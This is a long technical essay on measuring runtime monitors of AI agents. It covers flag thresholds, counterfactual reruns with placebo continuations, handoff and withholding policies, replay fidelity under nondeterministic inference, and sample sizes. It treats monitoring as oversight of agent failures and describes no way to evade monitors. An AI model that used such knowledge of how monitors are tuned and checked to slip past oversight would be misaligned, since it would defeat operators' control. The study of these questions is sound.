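An experimenter who used only worker A would conclude that monitor B is more than twice as good. Averaged over both workers, the monitors are almost equal, at 9.5 and 10.5 points, but each does better with the other family's worker. The choice of worker also affects Shapley shares. If the reference worker is an older model from the monitor's own family, the monitor may add little to it and receive a smaller share than it would with an equally capable reference worker from another family.

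Canale and Soulis's experiment comes close to such a grid, since three of its four workers also served as monitors, but they don't report results for each pair. One result counts against the simple view that a monitor misses the kinds of errors it makes itself. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was nearly the best monitor, although it had produced about two thirds of the failures. It reasoned at length as a monitor and not at all as a worker, so it may have caught mistakes that it makes only when it doesn't reason. It is unknown whether it would have done even better with another model's failures.

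The grid requires the same tasks for every worker and enough failures from each, so environments that can generate new tasks on demand are better suited to it. Monitors can share placebos, because a placebo depends on the run and the step but not on the monitor, and this reduces the number of extra placebos needed. The 13 diagnosing models gave 792 valid answers, which involved only 169 distinct combinations of run and step. When two monitors object to the same action, their shared placebo cancels out of the comparison between them.

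## Changing the flag threshold

An operator can also keep the same monitor and make it stricter or more lenient. If the monitor computes a risk score, the operator does this by moving the flag threshold. Under the usual rule, defined in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), the alarm goes off at the first step whose score crosses a fixed threshold.

If the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6, a run changes only if some step scores between 0.6 and 0.8, and only from the first such step onwards. The recorded scores no longer apply after that step, which is the usual limit of re-scoring logs.

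An operator can therefore use recorded runs to answer only some questions about a new threshold. If the monitor only logged its flags during the recording, the operator can find the first flag in each run under any threshold, and so the share of runs that would get at least one flag. The operator can't find the number of flags per run, because the second flag depends on how the worker responds to the first. If the monitor intervened during the recording, raising the threshold is harder to study, because at the first flag that the new threshold would drop, the log shows what happened after an intervention, and the operator needs to know what would have happened without one.

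### Catches and rescues

In the invented refund example, the current worker completes 70 of 100 tasks with the monitor. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold, which flags 20 more runs and leaves the other 80 unchanged. Of those 20, 12 had failed and 8 had succeeded. An operator who only re-scores the log would count 12 catches and 8 false alarms, and might conclude that the new threshold is right 60% of the time.

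The operator then reruns the 20 tasks from the first new flag, this time letting the monitor act on it.

| Recorded result | Runs | Succeed after the new flag | Fail after the new flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Success | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The lower threshold turns 5 of the 12 failures into successes and 3 of the 8 successes into failures, for a net gain of 2 successes. The flag did not change the outcome of the other 12 runs, although it was correct in the 7 failures and wrong in the 5 successes. The log alone only narrows the net change to between a loss of 8 successes and a gain of 12.

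Even the gain of 2 is uncertain. If flags were as likely to break a run as to rescue one, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 3 would occur 73% of the time. Restarting may also cause some of the changes. Suppose that in placebo continuations from the same 20 points, 3 of the failures succeed and 2 of the successes fail. There are then 9 successes without the new flags and 10 with them, so the lower threshold has added one success and 20 interventions.

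Only the runs with a changed decision need continuations, which limits the compute needed for rerunning. If the monitor can intervene only once per run, two thresholds that first flag the same step can also share their continuations.

The threshold also affects the Shapley shares. Suppose the gain of 2 is real, so the current worker completes 72 tasks, and the older worker goes from 50 to 56. The monitor's share rises from 15 to ½(56 − 30) + ½(72 − 60) = 19 points, and the current worker's share falls from 25 to 23, although the worker is the same. A monitor's share is therefore specific to one threshold. If the threshold is higher than any score, the monitor never acts and its share is zero.

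### What re-scored logs can support

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) contains a typical comparison of thresholds on recorded runs. Its monitor looks for repetitive behaviour in a coding agent, SWE-agent. At a threshold of 0.957, the monitor flagged only runs that failed, but it caught just 11.3% of the failures. At 0.750, it caught 85.2% of them, and 86.4% of the runs it flagged had failed. The paper recommends the higher threshold for automatic interventions such as resetting the agent, and the lower one for alerting a person.

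The second result suggests that the full monitor is only slightly more precise than flagging every run. The paper reports a precision of 85.9% and a lift of 1.02 for this monitor. If lift has its usual meaning, precision divided by the share of all runs that fail, then that share is about 84%. An operator who flagged every run would be right 84% of the time and catch all the failures. The recommendation about resets goes beyond the data, because nobody reset the agent in these runs.

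In the same simulation, the monitor would have saved an estimated 16,711 steps. That figure is sound if a flag ends the run, because the log then contains the steps taken before the flag, the steps avoided and any success lost. Re-scoring fails only when the run continues after the flag.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) uses unmonitored runs to set the threshold for live intervention. The monitor steps in when a coding agent spends seven consecutive steps in the same phase of its work. In unmonitored runs, the longest such stretch averaged 5.64 steps when the agent solved the problem and 7.61 when it did not. The researchers point out that this choice favours none of the interventions they compare. But a threshold that separates successes from failures is not necessarily the point at which advice helps most.

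Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues instead chose thresholds for their robot monitors by the loss resulting from the interventions. In five of eight combinations of monitor and intervention, the threshold with the lowest loss on the validation data produced no alarms on the test runs. In the two main conditions, where the robots were already good at their tasks, no monitor was demonstrably better than never intervening. Vasudev and colleagues likewise found no threshold at which their critic helped Qwen on HotPotQA. Any threshold study should therefore include never flagging as an option.

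### Predicting failure and predicting benefit

Moving a threshold cannot change how the score ranks the states. *Calibration Is Not Control* measures how much an operator loses when that ranking reflects the risk of failure instead of the benefit of intervening.

A failure score estimates only how likely the worker is to fail if it continues. The intervention advantage (the value of intervening minus the value of continuing) also depends on what the intervention would achieve. The score reflects this benefit only where the benefit happens to correlate with the likelihood of failure.

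A threshold on the failure score can't select the right action in two states that have the same score but need different actions. Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0. Each step subtracts 0.01, and handing the task to a stronger agent subtracts 0.05. Two states both have a failure score of 0.82, and in both the worker would fail after five more steps, so continuing is worth −1.05. In the first state, the stronger agent would succeed in five steps, so the handoff is worth 0.90, which is 1.95 more than continuing. In the second, the stronger agent would also fail after five steps, so the handoff is worth −1.10 and the best choice is to quit.

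A threshold on failure risk works when the intervention has the same value in every state, though real interventions seldom do. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −0.5, and intervening guarantees a correct answer but carries a penalty of 0.1. If the failure probability is p, continuing is worth (1 − p) − 0.5p = 1 − 1.5p and intervening is worth 0.9, so the system should intervene whenever p exceeds 1/15.

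Recalibrating the score with a strictly increasing function does not help, because the operator can still choose only among the same sets of states. If recalibration turns 0.6 into 0.35, the states above 0.35 on the new scale are the same ones that were above 0.6 on the old scale. The flags change only if the operator keeps the old number as the threshold, which amounts to moving the threshold. This probably explains why calibration cut interventions by 71% for one of the workers tested by Vasudev and colleagues, who used a threshold of 0.6 throughout.

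To measure the loss, the researchers replayed recorded runs of two small models on ALFWorld's household tasks. They kept a replay only if it matched the original at every step. From each test point, they tried letting the worker continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Letting the worker continue serves the same purpose as a placebo continuation. A decision rule's regret is the value of the best option minus the value of the option the rule picks, averaged over the test points. The 568 test points came from 84 tasks and were spread over 26 repetitions of the experiment.

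In the central comparison, every monitor used the same 26 features of the run so far, the same learning method and the same procedure for choosing two thresholds, which divide the score into regions for continuing, intervening and quitting. Only the quantity that the monitor learned to predict was different. (The last row of the table uses two predictions and compares them directly.)

| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret |
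|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 |
| The value of continuing | 0.451 |
| The intervention advantage | 0.152 |
| Whether the intervention succeeds | 0.124 |
| The value of intervening | 0.094 |
| The values of both continuing and intervening | 0.069 |

Switching from predicting failure to predicting the value of intervening removed about four fifths of the regret. Using the advantage instead does slightly worse, probably because the system can also quit. An advantage near zero can mean that both branches succeed or that both fail, and the system should quit only if both fail.

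Better thresholds recovered only part of the loss. A standard version of the failure score had a regret of 0.506. When the researchers chose its thresholds using the test results, which no operator could do, regret fell to 0.275. A score trained on intervention outcomes reached 0.229 without using those results. Better thresholds fell short because the highest failure scores include both states where intervening is best and states where quitting is best. In a separate analysis of the pooled data, a recalibration method that can give different scores the same value raised the failure score's regret from 0.358 to 0.462.

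The researchers ran each branch only once, but this seems to have mattered little. When they repeated the branches five times at 72 of the points, the best action changed at only three of them.

A more serious limitation is that the expert in these comparisons is a planner built into ALFWorld. It completes the task unless no solution exists or the 20-step limit runs out, so interventions are far more valuable than most real ones. Training on intervention outcomes still helped when the expert made random moves up to 40% of the time. When the expert instead stopped after two or three steps, all the single scores trained on intervention outcomes did worse on average than the failure score, and only the pair of predictions did better. The tests with these weaker experts had only six repetitions each.

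### Fewer handoffs and more successes

The same paper includes a live test on 300 new tasks, in which GPT-5.4 replaced the perfect expert. After every step, a controller decided whether the small worker should continue, hand over or quit. The researchers trained the controllers on branches that used the same handoff and froze them before the test.

| Policy | Handoffs | Successes | Failures | Quits | Average value |
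|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand off | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Act on the failure score | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Act on predicted results of each option | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.020 |

The controller in the last row handed off less often than the one using the failure score and succeeded more often. It also succeeded more often than the policy that always hands off, so the small worker presumably solves some tasks that GPT-5.4 does not.

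GPT-5.4 contributes to these successes by finishing the tasks it receives. But it is the same in the last two rows, so the 8-point difference between them comes from better decisions about when to use it and when to quit. The experiment cannot separate the effects of those two skills. The training target may not account for the whole difference, because the better controller also reads all the features directly instead of a single score.

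Quitting after the first step of every task would have scored an average of −0.010, only 0.030 below the best controller, and the paper gives no confidence interval for that gap. The gap is small partly because a failure subtracts as much from the score as a success adds. An operator who loses little from a failed attempt would value the extra successes more.

The benefit also depends heavily on the type of task. These are the offline results for four benchmarks:

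| Benchmark | Intervention | Regret with the failure score | Regret with the better controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Perfect expert finishes the task | 0.506 | 0.110 |
| ScienceWorld | Three correct actions, then the worker resumes | 0.245 | 0.169 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | The same model answers again | 0.423 | 0.394 |
| HotpotQA | The same model answers again | 0.436 | 0.417 |

The gain on HotpotQA is compatible with zero. On these two reasoning benchmarks, a second answer from the same model may be too weak an intervention for its timing to matter much. To test this, the researchers replaced the second answer in the data with a correct one. The gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, which fits that explanation, but the gain on HotpotQA rose only from 0.043 to 0.052, possibly because the failure score there already contains most of the information the decision requires.

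An operator who wants to train a monitor this way needs an environment that can be restored. Running both the continuation and the intervention took about twice as long as running the continuation alone. In a separate test with four possible actions, running only the quarter of the extra branches where the predictions were least certain achieved 92% of the improvement.

### When the monitor withholds answers

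Withholding an answer ends the run, so recorded results are informative in this case. Gurram tested a monitor made of simple rules that stops the worker at the second tool error, a threshold on the error count, and withholds any answer containing a number that appears in no tool result.

Withholding answers reduces the number of wrong ones, even if the monitor picks at random. Gurram therefore compares the monitor with random withholding at the same rate. In an offline replay of 442 runs of GPT-4o-mini, with a language model judging the answers, the error rule alone did slightly better than random, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). When the system showed the worker which parameters each tool expects, most malformed calls disappeared. The error rule then fired in only 2.7% of runs, and the full monitor did worse than random. A threshold that suits one setup can evidently stop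 being useful after a small change to the worker's instructions.

The live comparison, which used the stricter validator, covered 475 tasks. The worker answered 144 correctly without the monitor and only 41 with it. The monitor withheld 186 answers, which count as neither correct nor wrong. The remaining figures in this table are calculated from those Gurram reports.

| | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
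|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 144 | 331 | 0 |
| With the monitor | 41 | 248 | 186 |
| Unmonitored results, leaving out the same 186 tasks | 58 | 231 | 186 |
| Unmonitored results, leaving out 186 tasks at random | 88 | 201 | 186 |

The drop from 144 to 41 correct answers overstates the effect of withholding. On the 186 tasks where the monitor stepped in, the unmonitored worker was wrong on 100 and right on 86. Withholding those answers lowers the number of correct ones from 144 to 58. The further drop from 58 to 41 is on tasks where the monitor let the answer through, so its interventions can't have caused it. The two sets of runs took place two days apart, and identical runs of this model disagree on about 15% of results. That would be roughly 43 of the 289 answered tasks, although most of those changes would have to be from right to wrong to explain the drop. The answers let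 through would also be worse if the monitor tended to withhold good ones.

The monitor does worse than chance by either figure. Withholding answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones, compared with the 100 the monitor caught.

The monitor reduced wrong answers by 83, but the operator would do better to release every answer or none, however harmful a wrong answer is. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, the live figures favour the monitor over no monitor only when 83c > 103, so c must be above 1.24. The monitored system is better than no answers at all only when 41 > 248c, so c must be below 0.17. No value of c satisfies both conditions.

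The choice of outcome measure could have hidden this. Under the crude text match, the monitor reduced wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% of 600 tasks. Random withholding reduced them only to 37.1%, so the monitor appeared to have some skill.

Some mistakes also don't add to this count, so no threshold on it can catch them. For example, if the worker looks up the wrong patient, the tool returns a valid record and no error. In 374 runs where Gurram planted such a mistake, the error rule fired 3.2% of the time, compared with 3.5% on the same tasks without the mistake.

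### A threshold with a limited false-alarm rate

Instead of comparing thresholds by their results, an operator might fix an acceptable rate of false alarms and derive the threshold from it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, do this for a monitor that accumulates evidence over a run. At each step a learned rule either fires or does not. It might fire, for example, when the worker keeps repeating an action that has already failed. The evidence starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

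exp(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(λ)),

where X is 1 if the rule fires and 0 otherwise, p₀ is a reference rate of firing, and λ sets how strongly one step counts. The monitor intervenes when the evidence reaches 1/α.

The idea comes from gambling, where a player who starts with 1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. Similarly, if the rule's expected rate of firing stays at or below p₀ in all but a share ε of the runs that would succeed, the chance of a false alarm in such a run is at most α + ε, however long the monitor watches. The full guarantee adds terms because the rule comes from data. It also assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones and that leaving out one recorded run would rarely change the monitor's behaviour much.

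In their experiment, Chen and colleagues used p₀ = 0.78, λ ≈ 0.328 and α = 0.01. With these values, each step on which the rule fires multiplies the evidence by about 1.066, and any other step multiplies it by about 0.768. The evidence passes 100 after 73 firings in a row, and each step on which the rule doesn't fire cancels about four firings.

Chen and colleagues learned the rule from 180 runs of a small coding agent and tested it on 120 others, made up of 98 failures and 22 successes. The monitor would have stopped 29 of the failures and 3 of the successes, saving 34.46% of the tokens. The share of finished runs with correct results would have risen from 18.33% to 21.59%, but the number of correct results would have fallen from 22 to 19. They could work this out from recordings because the intervention is to stop the run.

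The false-alarm rate of 3 in 22, or 13.6%, is difficult to compare with the guarantee. The experiment set ε to 0.1, so even the simple bound is 11%. With only 22 successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%.

Two of the stopped runs show why a different threshold would not have removed the false alarms. In one, the agent kept attempting an edit that could not work, and the run failed. In the other, the agent had already changed the relevant setting and was on its way to success. The rule fired on each of the first 73 steps in both runs, so the evidence was identical, and any threshold would have stopped both runs or neither by step 73.

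The guarantee controls the chance of interrupting a run that would have succeeded by itself. This limits the damage, because those are the only runs an intervention can break. In the test, 3 of the 32 flagged runs succeed without intervention, so intervening could not have lost more than 3 successes. But the guarantee doesn't cover how many failures an intervention would turn into successes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on the rest of the run depends on the application, and they suggest several responses, including handing off to a stronger model and demanding a new plan. A stronger model that took over at the flagged points would have to complete at least 4 of the 32 runs to raise the total, and finding out whether it can requires running the continuations.

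## How faithfully a run can be replayed

A branch from a restored state shows what the worker would have done only if the restoration is accurate. Placebo continuations cancel many restoration errors, but they can't show that the worker was ever in the restored state. Checking that requires restoring runs without changing anything and measuring the fraction that match the originals, called the replay agreement rate. This rate was 72% for the coding runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. Dropping the runs that don't match makes the remaining branches more reliable, but the results may then not hold for the kinds of run that replay badly.

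### What has to be restored

A complete restoration covers four things:

- The state of the environment, such as the shop's database, its files and the e-mails already sent.
- The state of the running program. This includes open connections and the position of every random number stream. A generator produces a fixed sequence from its seed, so one needs both the seed and how many numbers the program had already used.
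- The history that each model saw. Claude Code's monitor never sees tool results, for example, so giving it the worker's full transcript would test a different monitor.
- Both models, in the same versions, with the same settings and serving software.

These parts must also be consistent with each other. Suppose the monitor blocked a refund at step 12, and an experimenter restores the run at step 20 and deletes the refusal from the worker's history to see how an unmonitored worker would continue. The history now suggests that the refund went out, but the database contains no payment. An unmonitored run could not have reached this state, because the payment would have gone through. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) explains that editing only the history measures the effect of what the agent reads. To measure the whole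 effect of an event, an experimenter has to branch before it or change the history and the environment together.

Restoration can also fail without an error message. In AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using a version in memory. They noticed only because they compared a hash (a short code computed from the data) of the restored database with that of the original. After they cleared the memory, all 25 restored copies matched.

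### Exact and distributional replay

An exact replay repeats the original run step by step if nothing is changed. A distributional replay only has to give each outcome its original probability. If the worker had a 60% chance of success from the branch point, 60% of the continuations should succeed in the long run, although any one of them may fail even if the original succeeded.

The removal effect and the intervention advantage are differences between averages, so distributional replay is enough to estimate them. A claim that this particular refund would have failed without the monitor requires exact replay with the same random draws, and assumptions about how those draws carry over to a run that diverges from the original. Log re-scoring requires the exact history the monitor would have seen, but no replay of the environment.

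The two kinds of replay also need different evidence. A single mismatch disproves exact replay. Establishing distributional replay requires deciding in advance how large a gap between restored and live success rates is acceptable, then showing that the actual gap is smaller. Finding no significant difference proves little, because a small experiment would rarely detect one even if it existed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that showing the gap is smaller than 5 points takes about 1,500 independent pairs of runs.

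### Identical snapshots, different continuations

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested exact replay in AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills hidden slots in a grid by calling tools. A fixed program that knew the answers, not a language model, made the calls and retried failed ones, with up to ten attempts per slot. The 24 test states came from six subject areas, two task sizes and two points in the run.

The researchers first checked their snapshots by restoring each one five times and comparing hashes. With random tool failures switched off, all 144 checks passed. The hashes also revealed all 45 single-field changes the researchers planted, but this method can't detect changes to anything the snapshot leaves out.

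Then they made tool calls fail at random, at a rate of 5% or 20%, with a separate seed for each state. The table shows how many of the 24 states had a continuation that differed from the live run.

| Starting point | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| New run with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| State rebuilt by executing the recorded steps again | 0 | 0 |
| Byte-identical snapshot, same seed | 9 | 20 |
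| Snapshot with the position of the random stream | 0 | 0 |

The tool failures came from a random stream shared by the whole program, and the snapshot did not record the stream's position. If the live run had used 30 numbers by the time of the snapshot, its next call would use the 31st, but a restored program would start again from the first. As a result, 38% and 83% of states diverged, close to the 45% and 84% expected from two unrelated sequences of failures, so reusing the seed barely helped. Saving and restoring the stream's position removed every divergence.

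The five clones of each snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position, so agreement between clones doesn't show that a restoration is correct. Checking a restoration requires a reference from outside it, either the live run or a state rebuilt by executing the recorded steps. Canale and Soulis make this kind of check by comparing every observation with the recording.

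Sharing a seed also affects the error bars. If five continuations start from the same position in the stream, a tool failure on the next call hits all five, so they are not independent tests. An experimenter who wants an average should use a different seed for each continuation. Using the same five seeds for the monitor's action and the placebo can then reduce the noise in the difference between them.

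It is unknown whether such divergences would change a language model's behaviour. The final grades matched those of the live run in every condition because the program retried until it succeeded. Comparing only final grades would therefore have missed the divergences, which did not affect this program's success rate. They might affect the success rate of a worker that gives up after two errors, or of one under a monitor like Gurram's, which stops the run at the second error.

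The 24 states were designed rather than randomly sampled, so the 9 and 20 that diverged don't estimate how often snapshots fail elsewhere. When all states shared one seed, 18 and 24 diverged, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp chose the lower counts as their main result after seeing both. The repair also doesn't prove that the snapshot is now complete. Even if the states were a random sample, finding no divergence in 24 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

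### Why models vary at temperature zero

Runs can differ even at temperature 0, as Bjarnason and colleagues found. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gave the explanation that later work builds on. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Starting from 10²⁰, adding 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how it splits up long sums. The same request therefore gets slightly different token scores depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and every later token may change too.

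The server produces the same output when given exactly the same batch, but a single user can't control the other requests in the batch. Many people had attributed the differences between runs to processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got identical results.

The lab also asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

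These differences can affect the final answer as well as the wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the server load altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 arithmetic problems (2.5%). An agent makes many calls, and its replay can diverge at each one.

The temperature setting may have no effect on hosted models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interface rejects the setting for its reasoning models, though the same request succeeds through the intermediary OpenRouter, and that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but does not apply it. A log entry of "temperature 0" is therefore weak evidence that the model ran at that temperature.

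Fixing the seed makes a run only somewhat more reproducible. OpenAI describes outputs with a fixed seed as "mostly deterministic" and supplies a fingerprint identifying the combination of weights and infrastructure. Microsoft warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent requests to a hosted model with the same seed at temperature 1, and none of four comparable calls reproduced the original output. All 34 calls on a server they controlled did. The hosted service returned no fingerprint, so it may have discarded the seed.

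### What deterministic inference offers

Thinking Machines Lab replaced the affected calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 descriptions of Feynman were then identical. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, now have modes based on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of 50 trials each, in which SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs and its deterministic mode produced only one in every test. Both programs also accept a seed for each request, so runs above temperature 0 can be repeated too.

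The guarantee depends on the model and the configuration. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the models' raw token scores bit for bit while varying the batch, how the server split the prompt, and the reuse of earlier results. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores matched in all 784 comparisons under vLLM's deterministic mode. On Gemma 3 4B, all four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang had mismatches in every category. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3 as tested, and still labels the feature as beta. Scores can differ without changing a token, so these results don't show how often the text would differ. Qin and colleagues also built their own server, Vosti, and proved under stated assumptions that it is deterministic.

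Deterministic modes are slower. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34%. In later tests on larger models, Xin and colleagues found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard ones, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *LLM-42* (2026) enforces determinism only for the requests that need it. A simpler option for small experiments is a local model with a fixed seed, which Shah observed replays exactly if it handles one request at a time.

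An operator has to turn on determinism before recording a run, because a deterministic server repeats its own output every time but may never reproduce a run from an ordinary server. The operator also needs control of the server, which rules out exact replay for most hosted models. Studies of those models have to average over repeated runs.

### Feeding the transcript back

As a model writes, the server keeps intermediate results for every token so far. Most replay methods discard these results and feed the transcript back in as a new prompt. The server then recalculates them for many tokens at once instead of one at a time, so it adds numbers in a different order and arrives at a slightly different state.

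Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on arithmetic problems. He picked positions where the model's top two candidate tokens were close, let the model continue several times from each candidate, and subtracted one candidate's success rate from the other's. This has the same form as comparing a monitor's action with the placebo. He made the comparison three times with identical seeds: twice from the saved state and once after feeding the transcript back.

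The main experiment compared 636 estimates, with four continuations per candidate. Feeding the transcript back changed whether the estimate was positive, zero or negative in 33.8% of cases. But 15.1% also changed between the two runs from the saved state, so the excess was 18.7 percentage points. Across six configurations and three models, the excess ranged from 14 to 28 points. These percentages exclude estimates that were zero in all three passes. Counting only estimates that were non-zero in the first pass is fairer, because feeding the transcript back can't affect which ones are selected. On that basis, the excess in the main experiment falls to 11.7 points.

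Most of the changes were to or from zero. Only 3.9% of the estimates switched between positive and negative, compared with 1.1% for the two runs from the saved state. The average estimate moved by about one point (−0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to +0.006), so averages over many runs are largely unaffected.

Picking out individual steps is much less reliable. Matteson selected the tokens with an estimated effect of at least 50 points under each method. The number selected under both methods, divided by the number selected under either, was 0.68, compared with 0.84 for the two runs from the saved state. A researcher who uses a few replays to identify the decisive step could therefore get a different answer just by repeating them, and feeding the transcript back makes this more likely.

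When Matteson repeated part of the experiment with vLLM's deterministic mode, all three passes were identical at all 395 tokens tested. This is good evidence that the server's arithmetic caused the differences. But he never compared two fed-back runs with each other, so the excess may come partly from different batches rather than from the recalculated state. The test also covers only one kind of task and only tokens where the model was nearly undecided. Matteson develops a tool for saving model states, so he has an interest in the result, though his first recommendation is someone else's deterministic software.

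Feeding the transcript back probably matters little in a study that samples every continuation afresh, such as Canale and Soulis's. Ordinary sampling noise is larger than the effect of feeding it back, and both sides of the comparison get the same treatment.

### Two models to reproduce

A replay of the whole system reruns two models, and each adds variation. Suppose the monitor changes its verdict 2% of the time when given the same input again. A run with 17 checkpoints then has a 29% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁷) of at least one changed verdict, if the changes are independent. If the worker also has a 1% chance of changing its action at each of 40 steps, the chance that the whole run matches is about 47% (0.98¹⁷ × 0.99⁴⁰).

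One can measure the two rates separately by sending each model its recorded inputs again, one call at a time, without executing anything. A changed answer then can't affect later comparisons. Such effects are a serious problem when one regenerates whole runs. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's hosted test, 52 of 56 calls could not be compared because the regenerated run had already diverged from the original. One should compare the worker's actions and the monitor's verdicts, along with the monitor's reasons if the worker reads them, because a differently worded approval that the worker never sees has no effect on the run.

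Borderline verdicts are probably the least repeatable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation hardly matters for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but is significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If a monitor is about equally likely to write "allow" or "block", a change in server load could change the verdict. Small threshold changes also affect borderline cases, so this noise is a particular problem for threshold studies.

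A removal effect should normally include the variation in the monitor's verdicts, because the deployed monitor's verdicts vary too. The operator wants to know the monitor's average contribution, and replaying one fixed set of verdicts would measure only the contribution of that set.

A run can't be replayed faithfully once a model version it used is gone. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers in June 2026 that it would remove older image models from its interface on 1 December. A model's name may also stay the same when the version behind it changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes `chat-latest` as a name whose underlying model the company regularly updates, so a log that records only that name does not identify which version ran.

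In the refund example, the current worker completes 70 tasks with the monitor and 60 without it. If the monitor is retired, the operator can still run the worker alone and compare the result with the recorded 70, provided that the tasks, the worker and the settings are unchanged. If the worker is retired before anyone has run it alone, the operator can no longer find out that it would have completed 60. Running a different worker wouldn't replace that result, because the effect of removing the monitor depends on the worker. Operators should therefore run the worker without the monitor while both versions are still available.

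### A reporting checklist

A replay study of a worker and a monitor should report:

- the dated version of each model, the provider or serving software, the sampling settings, and whether the provider honours them;
- how the experimenters restored the run (from a snapshot, by executing the recorded steps, or by feeding back the transcript), and whether this covered the random streams;
- how many restorations they attempted, and how many failed or were left out;
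- the replay agreement rate against the live run or an independently rebuilt one, separately for tool results, worker actions, monitor verdicts and final outcomes;
- how often two identical replays disagree with each other, and whether the check detects a deliberately planted change;
- whether the claim needs exact or distributional replay, and for distributional replay the margin set in advance;
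- the number of tasks, the number of runs per task, which conditions shared seeds, and the smallest effect that the study could reliably detect.

### How many tasks a 10-point effect takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a removal effect of 10 points at the 5% significance level, an operator needs a standard error of at most about 3.6 points. The effect must be at least 2.8 times its standard error, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance.

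If the two conditions use different tasks, with success rates of 60% and 70%, each condition needs

n = 2.8² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353 tasks,

or 706 runs in total. Using the same tasks in both conditions takes fewer. If q is the share of tasks whose result changes in either direction and δ is the removal effect, then

n = 2.8² × (q − δ²) / δ².

The earlier example had 16 recoveries and 6 disruptions per 100 tasks, so q is 0.22 and the operator needs 165 tasks, or 330 runs. With 100 tasks, the chance of detecting the effect would be about 59%. If noisier models raised q to 0.40, the operator would need 306 tasks, so a pilot to estimate q is worthwhile.

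Repeating each task reduces the noise from individual runs, but it does nothing about the differences between tasks. The earlier breakdown, in which 24 of 100 tasks were coin flips and the monitor always rescued 10, gives these figures:

| Runs of each task per condition | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 330 |
| 2 | 118 | 472 |
| 5 | 90 | 900 |
| Unlimited | 71 | – |

New tasks are therefore a better use of money than repetitions, as long as the operator can get them. Repetitions help when tasks are scarce, but fewer than 71 tasks would not be enough no matter how often the operator ran them.

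These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If an environment generates five similar refund tasks from each template, and the monitor's effects within a template have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of tasks rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, from 165 to 297.

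## What chance hides about a single run

With enough tasks, an operator can measure the removal effect as precisely as the budget allows. Suppose the refund figures are exact, so the current worker completes 60% of tasks alone and 70% with the monitor. A manager now asks about one monitored run that succeeded on Tuesday: would it have failed without the monitor? Running more tasks doesn't help, because each run takes place either with the monitor or without it. Nobody sees both results for the same run with the same chance events, and the two success rates fit very different answers:

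| Per 100 runs | The monitor never spoils a run | The two results are unrelated | The monitor rescues as many runs as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoveries | 10 | 28 | 40 |
| Disruptions | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| Success either way | 60 | 42 | 30 |
| Failure either way | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| Share of the 70 monitored successes that needed the monitor | 14% | 40% | 57% |

Recoveries exceed disruptions by 10 in every column because the two rates differ by 10. The middle column assumes that a run's result with the monitor is independent of its result without it, so 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of runs are recoveries. Each column results from a different coupling, the statistical term for a rule that matches the chance events in one version of a run with those in the other.

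The earlier paired table can't settle the matter either, because each of its pairs consisted of two separate runs.

### Bounds on the probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both occurred. This is the last row of the table. If b is the success rate with the monitor and a the rate without it, then

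max(0, b − a) / b ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(b, 1 − a) / b.

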